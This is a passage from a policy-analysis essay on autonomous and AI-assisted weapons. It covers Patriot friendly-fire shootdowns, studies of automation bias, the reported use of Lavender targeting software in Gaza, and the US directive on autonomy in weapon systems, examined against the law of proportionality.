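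Over a city, even intercepting a correctly identified missile can kill civilians, because the interceptor and the wreckage fall to the ground. Additional Protocol I counts acts of violence in defence as attacks, so the proportionality rule can apply to an interception, although it is less clear whether the rule protects the defender's own population. By 26 March 2026, the United Arab Emirates had intercepted 2,187 Iranian missiles and drones, and debris had killed 11 people, according to the Times of Oman's *Debris from intercepted missile kills two in Abu Dhabi* (2026). That is about one death for every 200 interceptions, and letting the missiles through would probably have killed many more people. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, lists the two people killed on 26 March, an Indian and a Pakistani national, after a reported interception above a street in Abu Dhabi.

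An explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain on 9 March 2026, which injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes, was harder to justify. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded from video and satellite images that a Patriot interceptor, probably American, had most likely exploded at low altitude above the houses. They thought a misfire was the most likely explanation. Bahrain denied any malfunction and said that the missile had hit an Iranian drone and saved lives, according to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). If Bahrain is right, the interception raises a question of proportionality. The older type of Patriot missile carries an 84-kilogram warhead, while the type of drone that Lewis and colleagues considered carries 50 kilograms, so an interception just above the rooftops may endanger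 residents as much as the drone does. A supervisor with a few seconds can hardly weigh those risks, but commanders could do so beforehand by setting a minimum altitude for interceptions over housing. This evidence does not establish whether the battery was in automatic mode.

### Two allied aircraft

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw it on their display as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

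The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found several contributing causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Programmers had based the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, so a descending jet could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little idea of what else was in the air. The crew also lacked the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

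The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an army study of how the system's designers had treated its human operators, puts it at less than ten seconds. The British investigators thought that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that they had followed the existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

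Commanders then put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look, but they kept the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

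Officials judged the soldiers more harshly than Hawley did. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, and that an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. Even if the officer was at fault, the second look failed because a person did not know, or forgot, what the machine would do next. An extra human step adds little safety if the people responsible for it misunderstand which mode the weapon is in.

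Neither shootdown broke the proportionality rule, because the rule protects civilians, not allied aircrew. But a supervisor who can't recognise a friendly jet would have the same trouble recognising an airliner.

### Trust in the system

Patriot batteries made eleven engagements in the Iraq campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistakes therefore amount to about 1 in 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the engagements. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very small rate of false alarms produces a large share of wrong targets, so trusting the software is most dangerous when enemies are rare.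 The task force found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

The army already had warnings. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the battery had positively identified too few aircraft in past exercises in the region. Operational tests had also shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but Hawley found that this information had not reached the training courses. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". The army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley blamed automation bias, which he traced more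 to designers, trainers and commanders than to the crews.

Immediately after the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley noted that waiting for approval would often take too long against a ballistic missile, but no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The army added oversight of firing decisions, revised the software, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

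The results were mixed. When the army tested new software in 2006, conditions that could lead to friendly fire were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 Hawley reported that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training courses had not become much longer, and the army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

Recent friendly-fire cases involve more direct human control. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter returning to its carrier in the Red Sea in December 2024. In March 2026, three American F-15Es were shot down, probably by at least one Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Toropin (2026), in *U.S.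 military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026. These cases support Heller's warning against comparing machines with an ideal human, but they can't show whether humans or machines err more often without a count of the correct decisions each made.

### Experiments on automation bias

An inquiry cannot measure how strong the bias is, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without the software, but experiments can make that comparison. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer gave no prompt for an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without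 it. When its recommendation was wrong, they followed it in about 65% of cases, even though accurate instruments were in view. The task was civilian, but it closely resembles a supervisor's job of noticing when an automatic system has gone wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This fits Hawley's view that crews need real expertise, and it suggests that a brief introduction to a system could lead crews to over-rely on it. However, the participants were members of the public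 with nothing at stake.

In a third study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants in a simulated drone mission identified targets as enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

In the 2026 experiment, by contrast, Israeli military personnel tended to distrust the targeting aid, so one cannot assume that every operator will over-rely on a machine. Over-reliance probably varies with training, stakes and time pressure. None of these four experiments tested a trained air-defence crew supervising a weapon that would fire within seconds. There is reason to expect such a crew to defer more, because a supervisor with a veto agrees by doing nothing, whereas a participant who takes a machine's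 advice has to give an answer.

### What a veto is worth

Supporters of the compliance position can point to a long record of supervised weapons stopping missiles that no human could have shot down unaided. A Phalanx in the Red Sea destroyed a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of a destroyer, according to the National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun*. US policy also treats supervised defensive weapons more leniently than other autonomous weapons. Despite his criticism, Hawley supports near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

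On this view, the failures of 2003 were management failures that can be remedied. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when the system deserves trust, to train on difficult cases instead of drills, and to use equipment that its designers tested with real operators early enough to change it. A display could also show why the software classified an object as it did, and warn that readying a launcher will make it fire. These measures are sensible, but Hawley himself doubts that training can do enough. Like Heller, he points to lapses of attention on long watches, and he says that expecting people to supervise a complex automated system reliably is "in many respects" unreasonable. More dependable remedies are narrower criteria for what counts as a missile, working IFF, and routes that keep friendly aircraft away from the batteries, none of which relies on the crew's alertness.

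Ban advocates reply that a person who can technically press a button has not made a judgment. Hawley's experience inside the army supports them. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but officials never clearly defined the term, and Hawley saw developers claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

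The legal significance of a three-second veto depends on whether the law is concerned only with effects or requires people to make the judgments, a disagreement that Boulanin and colleagues describe. If only effects matter, a veto's value depends on how much harm it prevents, so one that prevents a single mistake in ten still has some value. If people must make the judgments, a three-second veto cannot meet that requirement. At sea it doesn't have to, because the captain has already made the proportionality judgment by switching on the Phalanx in empty waters, and the veto is only a safeguard against error. Many ban advocates can therefore accept the Phalanx without contradicting themselves.

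The same reasoning limits how far the Phalanx can serve as a precedent. A supervisor watching a weapon that finds and attacks vehicles in a town would have to notice bystanders, estimate the harm and weigh it against the value of the target before the time for a veto ran out. A similar problem arises when people briefly review and approve targets that software recommends, as reported from Gaza, even though a person has to act before anyone fires. A government that relies on supervision in such places should be able to state how many seconds its operators have, what they can see, and how often they stopped a wrongful strike in tests where they hadn't been told to expect one.

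## Target recommendation software in Gaza

Lavender, the best-known targeting software of the war in Gaza, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers then decide whether to bomb them, so Lavender is a decision support system, not an autonomous weapon. Because a person approved every strike, humans were formally more involved than a Patriot crew that can only veto an engagement. Gaza is therefore a test of what human approval adds when software supplies the targets.

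Much of the public debate about Lavender stems from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software. All spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of what they said.

### How Lavender rates people

Israel's surveillance of Gaza covers most of its 2.3 million residents. According to the officers, engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned their characteristics, searched for them in everyone else, and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists characteristics such as often changing phones or addresses and being in a WhatsApp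 group with a known militant.

*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software is given examples of confirmed militants but no matching set of confirmed civilians. It learns who resembles a militant, and the army can measure its error rate only by checking people individually.

The software gives people scores, and someone has to set the threshold above which a person becomes a target. One senior officer, "B.", told +972 Magazine that his unit attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list included many police and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry whom he did not regard as militants, which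 made the software more likely to select civilians.

Among the other programs, the Gospel proposed buildings to attack, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked person entered their family home.

The IDF told the *Guardian* that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with a recording, obtained by +972, of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. The officer described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in May 2021 and stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the sources' description of the technology, but it cannot show how officers used it after October 2023.

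### Twenty seconds per target

In earlier wars, the sources said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing. Officers could not cross-check the evidence against tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90% correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

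For junior targets, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the person was a man. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The IDF answered that its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. In a September 2026 statement on *NAZA*, a documentary about the bombing, it added that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes. Neither answer refutes the allegation, because the first describes the army's rules rather than what B.'s unit did, and the second is compatible with B.'s account, in which he approved strikes himself.

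Bombing a man who is on the list by mistake is a failure of distinction, however few bystanders die with him. If the list has 37,000 names and an error rate of 10%, 3,700 people are on it by mistake. If reviewers catch half of these errors, they approve the other 1,850, about 5% of everyone they approve. The table adds two invented error rates for comparison.

| Error rate | Wrong names on the list | Left if reviewers catch half | Left if reviewers catch nine in ten |
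|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,850 | 925 | 185 |
| 10% | 3,700 | 1,850 | 370 |
| 20% | 7,400 | 3,700 | 740 |

These are approvals rather than deaths, because the air force did not attack everyone on the list. But checking the target's sex would probably catch far fewer than half the errors. According to B., the most common mistake arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man, all of whom would pass the check.

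The 10% figure may also be too low. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 13%. A lower threshold would probably raise the error rate, because it admits people who look less like known militants. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which runs ministries and a police force as well as an armed wing. The law permits attacks on a narrower group, made up of members of the armed wing and people taking a direct part in the fighting.

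### A preset number of civilians

Even if the software identifies a militant correctly, a strike on that person may be disproportionate. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians with each junior operative, regardless of that operative's importance. On several occasions it authorised killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander. One source said it authorised about 300 civilian deaths for Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander whom the air force bombed on 17 October 2023 without knowing exactly where he was.

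In 2021 a US general described much stricter American practice in the campaign against Islamic State, where a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command. The number of expected civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a low-level commander was usually zero, and for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30.

The IDF told the *Guardian* that it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target and does not do so "categorically". In October 2026 it went further, saying that its binding directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*).

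The strongest support for the sources comes from the *New York Times*. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each strike. It also reported that killing more than 100 civilians was authorised in some strikes on senior leaders. According to Country News, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said it had followed the law.

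The two investigations agree on the size of the allowance but not quite on its role. An officer authorized to risk up to 20 lives may still have to weigh each strike and refuse one that would kill 12 people for little gain. Abraham's sources said nobody did this for junior targets. If they are right, the allowance replaced the proportionality judgment, and every strike within the limit went ahead whether or not the harm was excessive. If the IDF is right, the number only determined who could approve a strike, which is how American forces use their estimates. The *Times* findings make the number hard to deny, but they do not settle which account is correct.

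Abraham's sources also disagree about how long the practice lasted. "A." said the high allowance applied for most of the time he served. "E." said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, to save munitions. The army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, so if E. is right, the software played a much smaller part in those attacks than the other sources said.

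Casualty records are of limited help because a death toll cannot show what commanders expected. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, which is consistent with a permissive policy.

Wrong names and stale locations also affect proportionality, because a strike that misses its target brings no military advantage. Three sources told +972 Magazine that the army had bombed a house when the target was not there. Another recalled a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved by 3 a.m., when the air force struck the building with two other families inside. If one name in ten is wrong, and one in ten of the correctly identified men (an invented figure) has left before the bomb falls, only 81 strikes in 100 reach a militant. A commander who knows this has to reduce the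 estimated advantage accordingly before comparing it with the expected harm.

The choice of weapon falls under the separate duty of precaution. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets because it did not want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. The IDF replied that a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that aircraft can release unguided bombs accurately. This reply does not address the complaint that a bomb that brings down a whole house was the wrong choice if a smaller one was available.

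### What a number does to the commander's judgment

Abraham's sources described a procedure in which software estimated the civilian harm, the target's rank, such as "junior operative", served as the measure of military advantage, and someone else had already set the limit above which harm was excessive. The officer only had to compare the estimate with the limit. This resembles the price tag that Zając proposes for military equipment, except that it applied to people in their homes.

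The estimate was less exact than it looked. The software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. Nobody watched the house to check how many people were inside. One source said the model was "not connected to reality" and recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. Nukta reported that the *Times* had also found a "crude statistical model". Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

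In a hypothetical street of ten houses, each house has ten registered civilians, and half of the residents have fled. The software estimates that five people remain in every house. But families usually leave together, so five houses are empty and the other five still hold ten people each. The total of 50 is correct, but the estimate is wrong for every house. B. said that after the first week the allowance fell to five for a time. All ten houses would fall within that limit, including the five with ten people inside. The error is worse in practice because the tracking software sends an alert when the target comes home, and he is more likely to come home if his family has stayed.

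Officers may also treat a casualty limit as a goal. According to Common Dreams' summary of the *Times* report, an order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Ynet reported that Michael Schmitt, who had proposed casualty ceilings for autonomous weapons with Thurnher in 2013, argued that mid-level officers might have read the daily cap as a "quota". The army later dropped the cap.

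According to B., when the allowance fell to five, his unit found it very hard to attack because it could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army then raised the number again, though nothing in his account suggests that the targets had become more valuable. Anyone who wants commanders to set such limits for autonomous weapons has to explain what would stop commanders from raising them when they start to prevent attacks.

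Automation bias, which the experiments on supervision measured, explains only part of this. B. trusted the software and preferred a statistical mechanism to the judgment of "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", much as Heller prefers certified machines to exhausted recruits. But B. also said that his superiors shouted for more targets. Distrust like that shown by Israeli personnel in the 2026 experiment does little good if officers are ordered to accept the list and the harm is below the permitted number.

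### The dispute over the evidence in 2026

The film *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the allegations in September 2026. Abraham and Szor say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 investigation.

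They also make the graver accusation that the IDF killed civilians deliberately, which the IDF rejects. One officer said he heard families going about their lives before he cleared the bombing of their homes, and that he understood that "the objective is to destroy". If the purpose of a strike was to kill civilians, their deaths were not incidental harm, and no allowance for civilian deaths could make the strike lawful.

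The army's detailed reply, reported in i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), is partly persuasive. The film cites no military directives or records, and its accounts of strikes lack dates, places and casualty figures. The army also said the interviewees generally knew only the early intelligence stages and could not see the precautions that others added later. The reply is less persuasive against the 2024 article, which names particular strikes and quotes two officers who worked in target operation rooms.

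The IDF could settle much of this dispute by releasing approval logs that show the time spent on each target, the estimated harm and the reasons for approving the strike. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged that the army had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the systems. The casualty allowance is the best supported of the main claims because of the *Times* reporting, while the evidence for the 20-second approvals comes mainly from B.

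### The 2026 war with Iran

Israel again used AI widely in Operation Roaring Lion, its 2026 campaign against Iran. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's Matzpen unit, said that headquarters, pilots, naval vessels and soldiers in the field now all use the same system and data. The article establishes that the army used the technology and values its speed, but not how software proposed targets in Iran, how long reviewers had to check them, or how many civilians commanders were allowed to put at risk. The campaign therefore does not yet show whether human approval worked any better than it reportedly did in Gaza.

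### Weak approval or bad policy

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that the fault in Gaza lay with people. People set Lavender's threshold, chose to attack men at home, picked the bombs and decided how many people officers could endanger. The timing supports this argument, since the order that allowed officers to endanger 20 people came on the first day of the war, about two weeks before the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale. People also chose to keep the checks short. A ten-minute review of all 37,000 names would have taken about 6,200 hours, or less than two weeks for fifty analysts working ten hours a day. Ten minutes may not be enough to establish that someone is a fighter, but it would have given analysts time to ask whose phone it was.

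The army also reportedly faced political pressure to strike more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets."

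But Ben Daniel also concludes from this that AI gave the government the means to do what it wanted. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. The army could not have carried out a policy of bombing every junior fighter at home if it had investigated each person in the old way. The IDF says its tools reduced civilian harm by making targeting more accurate, according to a *Washington Post* report in the NZ Herald. Each strike could have harmed fewer civilians even if total harm rose, because faster targeting allows more strikes. The software was therefore part of the cause, even if people made every decision about how to use it.

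A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented these strikes, because a person ordered each one. A state that ignored the proportionality rule could also ignore a new treaty. In *Gaza*, Human Rights Watch asks instead that no targeting decision rest solely on a machine learning tool's recommendation. That rule would cover decision support systems, but B. could have claimed to comply with it by listening for a man's voice.

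Ban advocates conclude that human supervision is too weak a safeguard to rely on. The reported practice in Gaza supports this view where approval is a formality. It is much weaker evidence about approval by people who have time, independent information and freedom to refuse, because the army had reportedly removed those conditions for low-ranking targets. The army's slower prewar process may have prevented many wrong strikes, but there is no published count to prove it.

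The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that need approval for each strike, so an army could exempt a weapon from a ban by adding an operator who presses a button every 20 seconds. To prevent this, a treaty would have to specify what the operator must know about the target and the people near it, and require enough time to use that knowledge.

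## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, the same month Human Rights Watch first called for a ban. The directive is the fullest national rule based on the compliance position. It lets the armed forces develop and use weapons that select their own targets, provided that engineers, lawyers, senior officials and commanders each meet certain requirements first. It is an internal policy rather than a statute, so the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

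### A policy under revision

The directive received its first major update in January 2023, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), a commentary by Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the original directive. The update added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons programs through the approval process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

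On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether anyone could analyse the risks to civilians and American troops in so short a time, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a veteran of such policy work, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but hardly for an overhaul. In late July, Just Security described the update as "pending". On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still listed revising the directive's review requirements among the popular remedies for slow procurement. Any such revision would start from the 2023 text.

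### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon's design must let the people who use it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, since it lets officials field autonomous weapons, which by definition need no such approval. The judgment it requires covers the use of force as a whole, including planning. A commander who chooses the type of target, the area and the duration may therefore have exercised enough judgment before launch, as Schmitt and Thurnher argued.

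A department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". In its usual technical sense, "in the loop" means that a person approves every strike, which the 2023 text does not require. If the official meant only that some person remains responsible, the statement is accurate but leaves open what that person must know.

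The directive is more precise about where autonomy begins. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A Ukrainian drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while a Harpy searching for any radar in its library is autonomous. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on.

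### The approval path

If the army wants a munition that searches a district for rocket launchers, three officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that there are plans to test it, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

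The army then has to test the munition under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the munition will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise break off or seek an operator's input. The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not demand the lowest possible risk, because a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

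A weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research as one of the three officials. They review test results instead of plans, and check that training and displays have been shown to let operators exercise judgment and that the full legal review is complete.

Some weapons are exempt from both senior reviews. The most important exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at equipment rather than people. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, as are those that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. All of these still need testing and a legal review, and the armed services must certify that operators are properly trained.

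The defensive exemption is reasonable for a Phalanx at sea, where proportionality is usually easy to judge. It is harder to justify for a weapon like the Patriot. The 2003 inquiries criticised its crews' training and their trust in its software, and without the exemption the senior officials would have to check both before fielding.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. A waiver removes the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon, but the weapon still needs a legal review and its design must still allow appropriate human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. The department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is.

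### Where proportionality comes in

The 2023 directive does not use the word "proportionality". Several of its steps are relevant to proportionality, but only the last involves the full judgment about a particular attack.

| Step | Who is responsible | What they can establish about civilian harm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The service developing the weapon, under Pentagon oversight | How often it strikes the wrong thing or causes more damage than intended |
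| Review before development | Three senior officials | Whether the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets" |
| Legal review | Military and department lawyers | Whether forces could use the weapon lawfully |
| Review before fielding | Three senior officials | Whether tests and training support lawful use |
| Use in battle | Commanders and operators | Whether the expected harm from this attack is excessive |

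The directive comes closest to the proportionality rule in its definition of an unintended engagement, which includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. Testers can therefore look for excessive damage, but only if someone first tells them how much would be excessive in the situation they are simulating.

The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon decide whether to carry out a real attack, and they must act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The directive sets no maximum search time or area. It requires the weapon to stay within the limits its commander intends, so a munition that reliably searches for nine hours because a commander set it to do so would meet that requirement. The directive leaves the commander to judge whether nine hours is too long for anyone to foresee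 who will be near the launchers.

### What a legal review can predict

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it is not bound by Article 36, which requires states to review new weapons. Wood and Hamilton note that it has nonetheless conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. American reviewers traditionally ask whether a treaty or custom specifically bans the weapon, whether its intended use would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. Proportionality is not on that list because it depends on the attack. For example, dropping an ordinary bomb on a market can be unlawful even if it would be lawful to drop the same bomb on a ridge.

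An autonomous weapon complicates this division of labour because its software does part of the work that reviewers used to leave to soldiers. Reviewers have to ask how well it recognises targets, what it does when an identification is uncertain, and whether it can detect bystanders. If it relies on a preset ceiling on civilian harm, they can check whether it holds fire when expected harm exceeds that ceiling, but not whether the ceiling will suit a future battle.

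Even a reliable error rate doesn't show how many mistakes to expect unless reviewers know where the weapon will be used. Suppose tests show that the munition mistakes 1 in 100 civilian lorries for a launcher. The expected number of mistakes is 0.02 if it passes over 2 lorries in a desert, but 2 if it passes over 200 on a supply road. A useful review would therefore approve the weapon for particular surroundings instead of declaring it lawful in general.

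Rare errors also take many trials to measure. If the munition makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. These figures hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

### Software that changes after approval

Armies have good reason to retrain a weapon's software during a war, because a model trained on last year's images becomes less accurate when the enemy paints its launchers, builds decoys or moves to different terrain. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a new version can take longer than producing the next one. With large models, a small change in the training data can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, so testers can't assume that 300 good results for the old version apply to the new one.

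The directive requires more scrutiny for larger changes. Any change after initial operational testing requires appropriate checks that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. Senior officials therefore don't have to review every correction, but someone must still decide when a series of small updates has become a substantial change. The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly, which helps them fix faults but also makes frequent changes more likely.

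Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, where engineers could consult them during development. This would reveal problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. Because companies would use the advisers at their own discretion, the arrangement could speed up an independent test of the finished version but not replace it.

The number of weapons needing such tests is likely to grow. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). But the administration's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). An approval path that relies on test evidence is less reliable when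 testers lack the capacity to produce it.

### Whether autonomy spares civilians

The United States also argued, in a 2018 working paper to the CCW on humanitarian benefits, that autonomy can help armies protect civilians in several ways. Automated recognition and guidance can make a strike more accurate. Munitions that destroy or disable themselves are less likely to kill someone after the battle. Software can improve forecasts of incidental harm and make commanders more aware of civilians nearby. Using a machine without a crew reduces the need to fire immediately in self-defence, so frightened soldiers make fewer hasty decisions.

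Each of these mechanisms is plausible, but most do not require a weapon to choose its own target. Guidance can steer a missile onto a target a person has selected. A self-destruct fuse works the same way whether a person or the weapon chose the target. A remotely piloted vehicle keeps a soldier out of danger just as an autonomous one does, so its operator can also wait before firing. States could therefore prohibit autonomous target selection among civilians and keep most of these benefits. The argument for autonomy is strongest where a person would be too slow, as in missile defence, or where jamming cuts the link to the operator and a weapon without onboard software would miss.

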